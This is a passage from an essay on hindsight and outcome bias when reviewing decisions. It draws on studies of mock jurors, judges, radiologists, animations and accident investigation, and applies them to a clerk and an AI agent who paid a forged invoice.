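The harm multiplies the odds by five in every row, but it changes the reviewer's opinion less when the record has already made the reviewer nearly sure either way. Learning of the harm adds 36 percentage points to the suspicion when there is no information about the check, but only 9 when there is a trace of it. A reviewer with a good log therefore has less excuse for judging by the outcome than one with only an accident report. A 36-point jump may be fair when nobody kept records, but for a well-documented decision it would mostly be outcome bias.

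Better information does not lead people to give outcomes less weight. In *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), one student would win $6 if a die landed on a winning number. This recipient started with one winning number, and another student, the buyer, could add up to four more for 50 cents each. The recipient saw how many numbers the buyer had bought, and could then pay 25 cents for each dollar deducted from the buyer's earnings, up to $4. The number bought showed the buyer's effort exactly, so the roll added no information about it. Recipients still deducted about $1.50 on average after a losing roll, compared with about $0.50 after a winning one.

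When students had to set the deduction before they saw the roll, their deductions followed effort twice as closely. Yet nearly 90% looked at the roll first when it was free, and 30% were willing to pay to see it. Strangers recruited online, who had no stake in the game, punished bad luck just as heavily. Others who had to guess a student's effort across the whole session guessed lower for unlucky students. Making a reviewer independent therefore does not remove the bias if the reviewer knows the outcome.

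The mistake also did harm. Taking a dollar from students who had bought fewer than four numbers made them buy slightly more next time, but taking one from students who had already bought all four made them buy fewer.

These results suggest that someone should grade the decision from the record before learning the outcome. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory but harder after an incident, because reviewers can usually infer from the fact of a review that something went wrong. A company could avoid this by mixing the harmful run with ordinary ones that contain the same warning, and asking a colleague who has not heard about the theft to grade them all.

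### Where the record leaves out attention and intent

The outcome is still useful evidence when the log omits what the reviewer most needs to know, such as how closely the clerk looked at the invoice. If a careful clerk would usually have spotted this forgery, the fact that it got through is evidence that she did not look closely. If the forgery was good enough to fool careful and careless clerks equally, the likelihood ratio is one and the theft is no evidence about her attention. The reviewer should therefore show the invoice to several clerks, mixed in with other invoices, and count how many let it through.

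Intent is even harder to judge, because someone who means harm has reason to leave a tidy record. Suppose one clerk in 10,000 works with thieves, and a forged payment is certain to go through with such a clerk but has only a 1% chance with an honest one. A successful forgery then raises the probability that the clerk colluded about a hundredfold, but only to about 1%. That justifies checking the clerk's other payments and nothing more severe.

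Other decisions by the same person usually give better evidence than one bad outcome. If the company's system records how long each warning stayed on screen, the 39 earlier payments would show whether the clerk normally read warnings or clicked them away. Those payments all ended well, so the theft cannot bias the reviewer's judgment of them. If the company still has the same model and settings, the reviewer can also give the AI agent the same invoice a hundred times. The share of runs in which it pays directly measures how it handles such a mismatch, and one theft adds almost nothing to that evidence.

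### Moral luck

Some philosophers hold that the outcome matters to blame in itself, not only as a clue to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two normally conscientious drivers who both forgot to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one car has a child in its path. The drivers were equally negligent, yet it seems natural to put more blame on the driver who hit the child. If that reaction is correct, this is a case of moral luck, in which we rightly judge a person for something that depends partly on factors beyond their control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the problem its modern form in the 1970s.

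Moral luck conflicts with what the encyclopedia calls the Control Principle, which holds that we can judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control. Criminal law is divided on whether luck should affect punishment. American courts punish murder more heavily than attempted murder, even when the victim survived only because they happened to stumble. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for an attempt as for the completed crime, at least for some offences.

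Nagel's argument makes the Control Principle hard to apply consistently, because luck also affects the situations people face, their characters and even their intentions. Anyone who discounts luck in outcomes has to explain why the other kinds should count, and if none of them counts, hardly anything remains to blame or praise. Michael Zimmerman replies that the driver who hit the child is responsible for more things, including a death, but is no more blameworthy than the other driver. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, also denies that luck changes what people deserve. He argues that responsible people have a duty to find things out, and that a correct account of this duty explains the cases that seem to require moral luck.

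Experiments suggest that ordinary people mostly agree with the Control Principle, which holds that people should be blamed only for what they control. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports that the great majority of people who compare a lucky and an unlucky driver side by side judge them alike. Judgments differ when separate groups each judge one driver. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, harm raised people's estimates of how probable it had been, how negligent the person was and how much blame the person deserved. In the first experiment, about a farmer who skipped flood protection for her workers' lodgings one year, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame once the researchers accounted for perceived probability and negligence. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, also traced the effect to differences in perceived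 probability. People who blame the unlucky driver more seem to do so because they think that driver took a bigger risk, which is often hindsight bias.

In the farmer experiment, however, perceived probability and negligence explained only about a third of the outcome's effect on deserved punishment. Nobes and colleagues (2023) likewise found that people usually assign severe punishment for an accident only when the person seems negligent and the result is bad. Baron and Hershey (1988) also gave a practical defence of rules that tie penalties to results. It is often hard to establish what someone knew, severe consequences are a clue to negligence, and such rules may set clearer precedents for other people.

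Even someone who accepts moral luck must first decide whether the person was at fault. The encyclopedia also describes two drivers who took every precaution, one of whom hits a dog that runs into the road, and notes that we are reluctant to blame either driver more than the other. If the clerk's decision to continue was reasonable that afternoon, the loss of £40,000 is no reason to blame her. If she should have phoned, as seems likely from the earlier figures, a believer in moral luck may blame her more than a colleague who clicked past the same warning on a genuine invoice. But both made the same mistake, and the company has the same reason to correct the colleague, even though no review will ever find the colleague's mistake.

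## Mock jurors judging whether a flood was foreseeable

Under American negligence law, people who suffer harm can win compensation by proving that somebody owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. Judges and jurors must base their decision about breach on what the defendant knew, or should have known, beforehand. But a case reaches them only after the harm, so they always know the outcome.

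In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). By this test, as by the earlier figures, the clerk in the payment case should have phoned the supplier. Courts can often put a price on the precaution and the damage, but they have to estimate P, which is the number that hindsight bias distorts.

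### The drawbridge in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played a 30-minute recording with slides to 76 Stanford University students. About a third of them listened to a planning hearing in which the city of Duluth had to decide whether to employ an operator for a drawbridge it had built. The operator would work in winter, when the river was usually frozen and no boats used it. Ice or debris could jam under the lowered bridge and make the river flood, and an operator could raise the bridge in time to prevent this. Employing one would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage. The chairman therefore told the students to vote for the operator if they thought the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

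The other students heard the same evidence presented as a trial. In this version, the city had not hired an operator, a loose barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing. The judge told the students to hold the city liable if the chance of a flood had been above 10% a year, based on the information available when the city made its decision. The same actors played matching parts in both versions, and the six witnesses gave practically identical testimony in each.

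| What the students heard | Number of students | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, an operator |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing before any flood | 25 | 24.0% |
| A trial after the flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| A trial after the flood, with instructions to guard against hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

Across the two trial groups, 57% of students (29 of 51) thought the city had been negligent to omit a precaution that three-quarters of the students who looked ahead rejected. The groups were small, so the true gap could be anywhere between about 11 and 54 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

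The students' probability estimates differed much less between the hearing and the trial than their verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski report average estimates separately for students who favoured the operator and students who did not. Combining them gives an average of about 9% a year at the hearing and 13% at the trial. This four-point difference had a large effect on verdicts because the 10% threshold lay between the two averages. Hindsight about likelihood therefore matters most in close cases. In the payment case, hindsight might make a one-in-forty chance of fraud look like one in twenty. The clerk should have phoned at either probability, but a £1,500 investigation of each warning would look wasteful at one in forty and necessary at one in twenty.

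The students may also have chosen a verdict first and then an estimate to fit it. Many wrote down either 5% or 15%, and among students who reached the same verdict, estimates hardly differed between the hearing and the trial. If so, the flood could have influenced their verdicts directly, which would be closer to outcome bias. Kamin and Rachlinski think hindsight bias drove the verdicts, but their data cannot separate the two explanations.

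They also concede that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, in which case the students at the hearing would have been the mistaken ones. The testimony gives those students some support, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood was even less likely if it required a jam as well as high water.

Unlike a real jury, the mock jurors did not deliberate and were not told that the bakery had the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that most civil claims settle before trial, so individual lawyers and clients often make the judgments that matter.

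### Warnings and stated odds

The judge twice instructed some of the students to guard against hindsight. Before the testimony, the judge asked them to consider how the events could have turned out differently. At the end, the judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. The city's lawyer also asked them to picture a winter without a flood. None of this made a significant difference, although groups of about 25 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the students never imagined the alternatives. In experiments where the method worked, such as the one with medical specialists in 1988, people had to write down their reasons.

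Temple Law School's *I'm Not an Eye Doctor, But I'm Here to Help You* describes a negligence case against a hospital in which a court applying Idaho's rules of evidence excluded an expert on hindsight bias. The court reasoned that the average juror already knows that hindsight is 20/20, which the students in the Duluth mock trial also knew.

Warnings may work better if they come before the facts. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, gave 132 people a short summary of one of two cases. In one, a prank injured an elderly person, and in the other, somebody who had attended a provocative rally killed two politicians. People who read a warning about hindsight before the summary put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, against 56.0% for those who read none. But everybody knew the outcome, so the experiment has no unbiased estimate to compare these with. The warning told people that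 they tend to overestimate, so they may simply have given lower numbers. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, the judge also gave a warning before the testimony, though after describing the flood, and it did not help.

Telling people the odds seems to help more. Kneer and Skoczeń added an expert witness to their story of the farmer who skipped flood protection for her workers' lodgings. The expert testified that the chance of a flood that year had been 5%. Without the expert, people who learned of a fatal flood judged the farmer more negligent than people who learned that nothing had happened (*d* = 0.61). With the expert, the difference fell to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that such testimony cancels out the bias, but the experiment had only 169 participants, so a smaller bias could remain. The difference in how much punishment people thought the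 farmer deserved fell by about half but stayed significant.

Showing people both possible endings before telling them which one had happened reduced the difference in negligence from 0.60 to 0.12. Asking them to estimate the probability before they learned the ending reduced it only from 0.61 to 0.46. When those people estimated again afterwards, the outcome affected their answers. A reviewer who writes down an estimate before learning about the theft therefore has to use that estimate when judging the clerk, rather than make a new one.

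### Whether professionals do better

Learning the outcome also influenced judges, who have more practice than students at setting information aside. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 165 judges an account of a prisoner whom a district court had penalised for repeating a failed claim. Each judge learned one of three results of the prisoner's appeal and then chose the result that had been most likely. Among judges who learned that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% chose upholding as the most likely result, compared with 27.8% of those who learned that the court had overturned the penalty and 40.4% of those who learned that it had ordered a lighter one. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a ruling on appeal is evidence of how appeal courts see such cases.

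A later experiment tested judgments of negligence itself. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave 84 German judges a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Judges who knew about the harm thought it was more foreseeable and found negligence more often, and the difference in foreseeability accounted for the difference in negligence findings. The groups did not differ significantly on whether some kind of harm had been foreseeable. The judges were about 31 years old on average, so the study provides little evidence about how a long career affects the bias.

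Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability*, tested more experienced people. They gave 633 European insolvency specialists, mostly lawyers and other practitioners with about 21 years of experience, a case about a chief executive's risky plan to rescue a company. Half learned that the company had gone bankrupt. Although they were told to ignore this, they put the chance of bankruptcy at 52.1%, compared with 48.5% among those who knew no outcome, a small effect (*d* = 0.20). The effect on their opinion of the plan was much larger. They rated it 1.4 points lower on an 11-point scale (*d* of about 0.66), and they held the chief executive more responsible. As with the anaesthetists' case summaries, part of the lower rating could be reasonable, because the 400-word text may have left out faults in the plan.

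Judges do resist hindsight when they decide whether the police had probable cause for a search. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) describes experiments in which judges ruled the same way whether they were considering a warrant request or already knew that a search had found evidence. Rachlinski and Wistrich think the judges relied on earlier court decisions instead of estimating a probability. If so, the reviewer of an action log might do better by comparing the clerk's decision with decisions the company graded before anything went wrong.

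### Rules against judging in hindsight

Some lawyers have proposed splitting trials, so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the injury. Conklin reports mixed results from experiments with split trials, and jurors can guess from the fact of a trial that somebody was hurt. *Hindsight Evidence* criticizes courts for having no consistent approach to evidence about outcomes, but American law restricts the use of hindsight in particular areas.

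Under the business judgment rule, courts will not ask whether company directors made a wise decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the matter. Strohmaier and colleagues quote the reasoning behind the rule, that "after the fact litigation is a most imperfect device". The rule protects directors who took a sensible gamble and lost, but it also prevents shareholders from recovering their losses from a foolish decision if the directors followed a proper process. Directors who skip the process lose the protection even when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after about two hours' discussion, although the price was well above the market's. A company could take the same approach and ask only whether the clerk had made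 the checks that its procedures required. Reviewers could often find this out from an action log, but the approach would excuse everyone who followed a bad procedure.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges and jurors must assess a police officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, "rather than with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The case concerned a diabetic man whom officers injured during an insulin reaction, after his hurried exit from a shop had made one of them suspicious. The standard protects an officer who shoots someone after mistaking a phone for a gun. The person shot may receive no compensation despite having done nothing wrong.

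The standard may protect officers less than the Court intended, because it relies on people's ability to disregard what they know. Conklin cites a 2006 study of a hypothetical shooting in which the suspect appeared to have a gun. People thought the shooting less justified when they learned that he had none, though the officer could not have known this. Judges must also consider what happened earlier in the encounter, because in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) the Supreme Court rejected looking only at the moment when the officer faced a threat. A reviewer who reads only the log of the payment run makes a similar mistake, because that log omits the 39 earlier warnings.

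Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if someone makes a change after an accident that would have made the accident less likely, the injured person cannot use the change to prove negligence, a defect in a product or the need for a warning. The change can still be evidence of something else, such as that the precaution was feasible, if the defendant denies this. Without the rule, a company that began to block payments to unfamiliar accounts after a theft would give its opponents an argument that it should have done so before, and it might delay the block for that reason. Under the rule, the company can act on its new estimate of the risk, one in twenty-one, without admitting that it was careless when the estimate was one in forty. However, jurors lose some useful evidence. If the company set up the block in ten minutes, for example, that would show how easy the precaution had been all along.

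Rule 407 works best when a judge can keep evidence of later safety measures from a jury. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a 1994 study in which judges took such evidence into account even after learning that it was inadmissible. A reviewer inside the company is in the same position as those judges, and probably knows about the new block before opening the log.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm their activity causes even if they were careful. American courts apply it to blasting, among other things. Nobody has to estimate how likely the harm seemed beforehand, so hindsight cannot distort the verdict in that way.

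One argument for strict liability concerns incentives. Kamin and Rachlinski warn that if courts judge precautions in hindsight, people will spend more on safety than the risks justify. Suppose a city faces a 9% yearly chance of a $1,000,000 flood and could halve that chance for $80,000 a year. The precaution is a waste, because it prevents an average of only $45,000 of damage a year. But if jurors always find the city negligent without the precaution and never with it, the city will take the precaution, because spending $80,000 a year saves it an average of $90,000 in compensation. Under strict liability, the city would pay an average of $90,000 a year without the precaution and $125,000 with it (the $80,000 plus $45,000 for the remaining floods). It would therefore rightly skip the precaution, and no one would have to judge what it should have foreseen.

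Strict liability has drawbacks too. Careful people pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and some may give up useful activities as a result. It can also still depend on foreseeability. Many American courts, for example, call a product's design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks.

Some legal writers want strict liability for AI. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. His main concern is catastrophe, but the principle could also apply to a firm whose agent pays bills with clients' money. If a forged invoice led the agent to pay a thief, the firm would have to repay the client even if nobody could have spotted the forgery. The client could use the log to show that the agent made the payment,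 but would not need it to prove that anyone should have noticed the forgery.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury to people and damage to private property or data, but not money that a business loses to a forged invoice.

A firm that had to repay its client automatically would still need to decide whether to reprimand the clerk, restrict the agent or change the rules on new accounts. Its reviewer would then have to judge the risk as it appeared beforehand, which a court applying strict liability would not have to do.

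## X-rays, animations and slow-motion video viewed after the outcome

Radiology is a good place to test whether a fuller record would make it easier for the company's reviewer to judge the risk as it appeared that afternoon, because an X-ray film contains everything the first reader could see and hospitals keep it for years. If complete records eliminated hindsight bias, a second reader who knew that the patient had cancer would still judge the first reader fairly.

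### Cancers visible in retrospect

In 1983, Muhm and colleagues re-examined the earlier chest X-rays of people whose lung cancer was found in a screening programme. According to Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 90% of the cancers were visible in retrospect, in one case on a film taken 53 months earlier. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, give 82%, apparently for the same study, and add that two or three physicians had read the earlier films as normal.

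Neither figure means that careful readers should have caught most of these cancers. The researchers knew that each patient had a tumour and where it was, whereas the first readers had an unmarked film. The figures also cover only people who turned out to have cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme reads 10,000 films, of which 100 come from people with an early cancer. A faint shadow appears on 90 of those 100 films, but also on 5% of the healthy ones, which makes 495. A reader who acted on every shadow would send 495 healthy people for tests to find 90 cancers. Someone who later reviews only the cancer patients' films will see 90 shadows that a doctor ignored, but not the 495 on healthy people's films.

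The figure is very different when all patients are counted. Noguchi, Yamashita and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports*, searched the reports on 135,251 examinations at a Japanese hospital for phrases such as "looking back". They found that 0.7% of the reports noted something an earlier report had missed. The true rate is probably higher, because radiologists do not always write down such findings and may be reluctant to record a colleague's mistake.

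Doctors may have already noticed a tumour that is visible on an earlier image. In *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier*, Tokgöz Akyıl, Abalı and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 people with newly diagnosed lung cancer, 76 of whom had earlier chest images. In 30 cases they found an abnormality that nobody had recognised. In another 22, doctors had seen the lesion and warned the patient, but the patient declined further tests.

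To find out what a careful first reader would have caught, researchers have to show the old images to people who do not know the diagnosis. *Previous mammograms in patients with impalpable breast carcinoma* (Harvey, 1993) did this with 152 earlier mammograms from 73 patients. Readers who did not know about the later cancer saw signs of it in 30 patients (41%). Readers who had the later mammogram beside them saw signs in 25 more, for a total of 55 (75%). Most of the extra signs were areas that looked denser in one breast than in the other, and Harvey concluded that missing them was not necessarily an error.

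*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers*, a Norwegian study from 2005, compared several ways of reviewing the same images. Six radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 231 women with interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screening visits. For the blind reviews, the researchers mixed in mammograms from other women, many of them healthy.

| How the radiologists reviewed the images | Share of the 231 cancers classed as missed |
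|---|---|
| Individually, without knowing the diagnosis | 19.9% |
| In pairs, without knowing the diagnosis | 23.4% |
| Individually, knowing the diagnosis | 35.9% |
| By consensus, knowing the diagnosis | 33.8% |

Discussing the cases with colleagues hardly helped the radiologists who knew the diagnosis, so a company should not expect a review panel to remove hindsight bias. The definition of a miss mattered even more. The share counted as missed fell to 1.3% when the researchers included only cancers that at least four radiologists had rated "probably malignant" or worse.

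Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist is negligent for failing to use reasonable skill and care, and that a careful radiologist may still overlook something most colleagues would have found. But jurors may struggle to apply this rule. Brady also quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once lay jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it.

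### Recognising a blurred image

Jurors who already know the outcome may misjudge how hard an image was to read. Harley, Carlsen and Loftus tested this in 2004 with photographs of celebrities that began as a blur and slowly became clear. People said when they recognised each face. After seeing the clear photograph, they tried to pick the degree of blur at which they had recognised it, and they chose a blurrier picture than the true one. They also expected other people to recognise faces that were too blurred to recognise. Warning them about the bias made no difference.

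Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, compared seeing the answer with being told it. They asked 97 students whether blurred photographs contained a person, and paid 60 others to estimate what share of those students had said yes. For photographs that the students found equally hard, the estimates should not depend on whether a person was there. But evaluators who saw the clear photograph beforehand gave estimates 35 percentage points higher when it contained a person. The gap was 18 points for evaluators who only read a sentence giving the answer, and 8 points for those who were not given it. Paying evaluators partly for accuracy did not remove the bias.

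Wu and colleagues think the clear photograph biased people more than the sentence did because it showed them where to look. People who had read the sentence still had to search the blurred image for a figure, so they experienced some of the task's difficulty.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Showing evaluators where the first viewers had looked reduced the evaluators' bias, whereas extra information that made the answer more vivid increased it.

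Radiologists can also see more in a poor image once they know what it contains. Schill and colleagues showed 34 radiologists mammograms with varying amounts of visual noise and asked whether each contained a mass or a calcification (a calcium deposit). At the heaviest noise level, they scored 0.60 if they had already seen the clear version and 0.55 if they had not, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across all noise levels combined, seeing the clear version first gave no significant advantage. An expert witness who honestly finds a tumour plain to see may therefore be wrong about what the first reader could see.

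A warning about hindsight bias appeared to help in one small experiment. Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, gave 16 radiologists 15 chest images, each with one lung nodule. The radiologists reduced the blur until they could detect the nodule, then increased it until the nodule disappeared. The two settings differed significantly, more so for faint nodules, and experience made no significant difference. After the radiologists were told about hindsight bias and repeated the task while trying to compensate, the difference was no longer significant. However, they could correct themselves by moving the blur setting slightly, and a reviewer who thinks that a warning sign was obvious has no similar control to adjust. The radiologists had also already done the task once, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

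### Accidents shown as computer animations

Lawyers sometimes use computer animations to show jurors how an accident happened. Neal Roese and colleagues tested their effect in *The Propensity Effect* (2006). Participants studied real traffic situations, either as text with diagrams or as animations. Some learned about a driver's error and the serious accident that followed, while for others the account stopped before the accident. Those who knew about the crash had to disregard it and estimate how likely a crash had been at the moment of the error, such as a decision to overtake (Jarrett, 2006, *Concerns raised about the use of computer animations in court*).

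Knowing about the crash raised the estimates in both formats, but the hindsight bias was more than twice as large with animations. One reason may be that an animator has to fill in details the evidence leaves uncertain, such as a car's speed when witnesses disagree about it. Visual reconstructions add clarity but mask gaps or uncertainty in the data, according to *Hindsight bias, visual aids, and legal decision making* (Fessel and Roese, 2011). According to *The Visualization Trap* (Roese and Vohs, 2010), an animation also makes other courses of events seem less likely because it depicts only one.

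People who watched an animation that stopped just before the crash rated a crash as more likely than those who had watched it happen, a reversal of the bias. Roese and colleagues called this the propensity effect and compared it to the feeling of "just knowing" where a moving object is heading. It did not occur with text and diagrams, when the animation stopped well before the crash, or when people paged through still pictures of the same situations at their own pace.

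This complicates the usual way of measuring hindsight bias, which is to compare people who know the outcome with people who do not. If the uninformed viewers see a clip that ends a moment before impact, their estimates are no longer a neutral baseline. Whoever prepares the clip knows the outcome and can easily cut it too late.

A later experiment may show the same problem. Calvillo and Gomes (2010), in *The hindsight bias in temporal predictions of animated automobile accidents*, asked people to stop eight animations as soon as they were certain an accident would occur. A second group watched each animation to the end and then stopped it where they thought a newcomer would be certain. The second group stopped the animations closer to the crash. Calvillo and Gomes call this hindsight bias, but someone who thinks a crash was obvious all along should stop the animation earlier. People who hadn't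 seen the ending may instead have felt certain too soon, as in the propensity effect.

### Slow motion and intent

Slow motion makes an event seem to last longer, which makes an action look more deliberate. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed people surveillance footage of a murder or replays of violent contact in professional football. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, people who watched in slow motion judged the action more intentional. The experiments did not measure hindsight bias, because every viewer saw the violent act and only the speed differed. But a reviewer's verdict can depend as much on whether the person had time to think as on whether the harm was likely.

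To estimate the effect on verdicts, the researchers also simulated juries by drawing groups of 12 from their participants. According to the University of Virginia, simulated juries that had seen the slow-motion version were more than three times as likely to agree unanimously on first-degree murder.

Even when viewers knew how much clock time had really passed, they still felt that the gunman had had more time to act and judged the shooting more intentional. Four more experiments, with 2,737 participants, tested showing people the footage at both speeds, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. This finding matters for the murder case. WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds* reports that the prosecution had argued that the jurors could not be biased because they had seen both versions.

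Studies of football referees disagree about how far this extends to experts. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, referees who watched tackles in slow motion were more likely to choose a heavier punishment on a scale from no card to a red card. In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, elite officials rated intent similarly in slow motion and at normal speed, and the researchers suggest that slow motion may help officials tell moderate offences from severe ones. Both results could be right, because a referee who sees how hard the contact was can punish a tackle more severely without thinking it more deliberate. The second study's conclusion is limited to highly trained officials, and few people who review incidents have comparable practice.

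### What carries over to an action log

The experiments used images and video, so applying their results to an action log is an inference. Some of the effects may be weaker with a log, because it contains no motion, which the propensity effect seems to require, and nobody has to guess its entries the way an animator guesses a car's speed. Turning the log into an animated replay would remove both advantages.

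A log probably also encourages the bias because a reviewer can read it as slowly as they like. If the clerk had four seconds between the warning and her click, the reviewer may spend an hour on the same two entries, and the click will look more considered than it was. Like the clock shown to people who watched the shooting, the timestamps give the true interval but may not change the feeling that the clerk had plenty of time.

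A reviewer can also stop at any entry, which may help, since the propensity effect disappeared when people could page through still pictures. But a reviewer who reads an entry alone doesn't face the other demands on attention that were present at the time. The mismatch warning appeared among everything else the clerk had to deal with that afternoon, much as the first radiologist had to inspect a whole film rather than one marked spot.

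The ability to search a log for a single term may distort a review the most. A reviewer who types in the supplier's name will go straight to the changed bank account, just as the clear photograph led evaluators to the figure in the blurred image. The clerk could not search for a fraud she did not suspect. Searching also makes it easy to select evidence by working backward from the outcome, a habit that the safety researcher Sidney Dekker criticises in accident investigators.

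Reviewers can also end an inquiry too soon once they have found something. Brady cites a classification of 1,269 radiology errors, 22% of which occurred because the reader found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. Similarly, a reviewer who has found the clerk's click may never ask who allowed the agent to pay unfamiliar accounts.

The eye-movement experiment suggests that a company could usefully add evidence of what the supervisor was attending to, such as a recording of the clerk's screen, to its records. A small 1987 study by Davies, cited by Wu and colleagues, adds support for having her type a note of her reasons. In that study, people showed less hindsight bias when they could consult notes of what they had thought before they learned the outcome.

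The company could also measure the bias for a particular log, as the Norwegian researchers did for mammograms. Besides the colleagues who grade the log without knowing about the theft, it could ask an equal number who do know to grade it. If two in ten of those who don't know and eight in ten of those who do flag the warning as serious, the lower figure is the better guide to how noticeable the warning was.

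## Sidney Dekker's critique of accident investigation

Colleagues who grade the payment log without knowing about the theft can show the company how noticeable the warning was, but not why the clerk let the payment through, which the company needs to know to prevent another theft. Sidney Dekker, who writes mostly about aviation and shipping, argues that investigators who know how an accident ended seldom find out why people acted as they did, because they stop once they have shown what people did wrong. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (2002) contrasts an "old view", in which human error causes accidents in otherwise safe systems, with a "new view", in which error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system.

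The old view has a long history. According to Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error*, the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found wide differences among observers, because the method then in use made them combine what they saw through the telescope with what they heard from a clock. Dismissing Kinnebrook had not made the method more precise. The clerk is the nearest person in the payment log who could have acted differently, and Woods and Cook write that the search for a cause still tends to stop at such a person.

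### How a record becomes a list of faults

Dekker's main example is the crash of an American Airlines jet into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The investigators attributed the crew's errors partly to haste. They cited the captain's request to keep the speed up during the descent and, ten minutes later, the first officer's remark that "we'll have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that they gathered the evidence of haste from more than half an hour of the crew's work, and that each remark had its own reasons at the time. An investigator who has settled on "hurry" as the explanation picks out the remarks that fit and skips what happened between them. A reviewer could similarly make the clerk look careless by putting her quick click next to a late email and a blank field on another form.

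Investigators also list what people could have done instead. US investigators wrote that a plane that crashed in Charlotte in 1994 could have survived the wind if the crew had held its nose 15 degrees up, set a particular thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. Dekker accepts that such counterfactuals may help people find precautions, but they don't explain why the crew acted differently. An investigator who works backwards from the crash finds a series of choices and sees the crew get each one wrong. The crew may not have seen any choice to make and carried on with what they were doing. The clerk's click on "continue" looks like a decision in the log, but to her it may have been a routine step in paying a bill.

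Investigators then look for a rule that would have led people to the right decision. Airlines and hospitals have so many procedures that an investigator can nearly always find one. The Cali report noted that a pilot had made a computer entry without checking it and without the other pilot's approval, contrary to procedures. But crews also depart from procedures on flights that land safely, so a departure before a crash explains little by itself. In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, Dekker points to the work-to-rule strike, in which staff bring an operation to a halt by following every rule.

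Dekker argues that investigators treat data that were available as data that people noticed. After the Cali crash, Boeing, knowing that the plane had hit a mountain, listed the instruments that would have shown the crew that they were turning away from their route. Dekker separates data that were physically present from data that people could observe, given their tasks, goals and where their attention was.

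### Rebuilding the situation from inside

Dekker's alternative is based on local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given what they knew, wanted and attended to at the time. Woods and Cook describe this rationality as limited because people notice only some of the data, know only some of what matters, recall only part of what they know, and often have conflicting goals. An action can be rational in this sense and still be a mistake.

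To find out why an action made sense, Dekker proposes five steps:

1. **Write down what happened, in order, in the language of the job.** For the clerk, this might be "bank-change warning appears; clicks 'continue' four seconds later". "Fails to check" would already be a judgment, and Dekker thinks even "decision making" is too broad a term at this stage.
2. **Divide a long sequence into episodes and explain where it starts.** Dekker doesn't believe that accidents have a root cause, so the starting point is the investigator's choice.
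3. **Find out how the world looked in each episode.** The investigator matches each action to what the equipment was doing and what it displayed at that moment.
4. **Work out what people were trying to do, what they were attending to and what knowledge they had in mind.** This shows which of the available data they could have observed. The 39 earlier warnings would enter the clerk's story here, along with any pressure to pay suppliers on time.
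5. **Retell the sequence in general psychological terms, and tie each term to evidence from the first step.** Investigators can then compare accidents in different fields.

In the clerk's case, the fifth step might conclude that she had learned to disregard the warning after repeated false alarms. *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* describes a similar case on a VIP jet, whose pilots ignored a warning light about the system that controls the plane's pitch. The light had been on for four months, and the pilots had no checklist for responding to it. Violent swings during the descent killed seven passengers who were not strapped in. Both accounts give a company reason to look for other warnings that its staff have learned to ignore.

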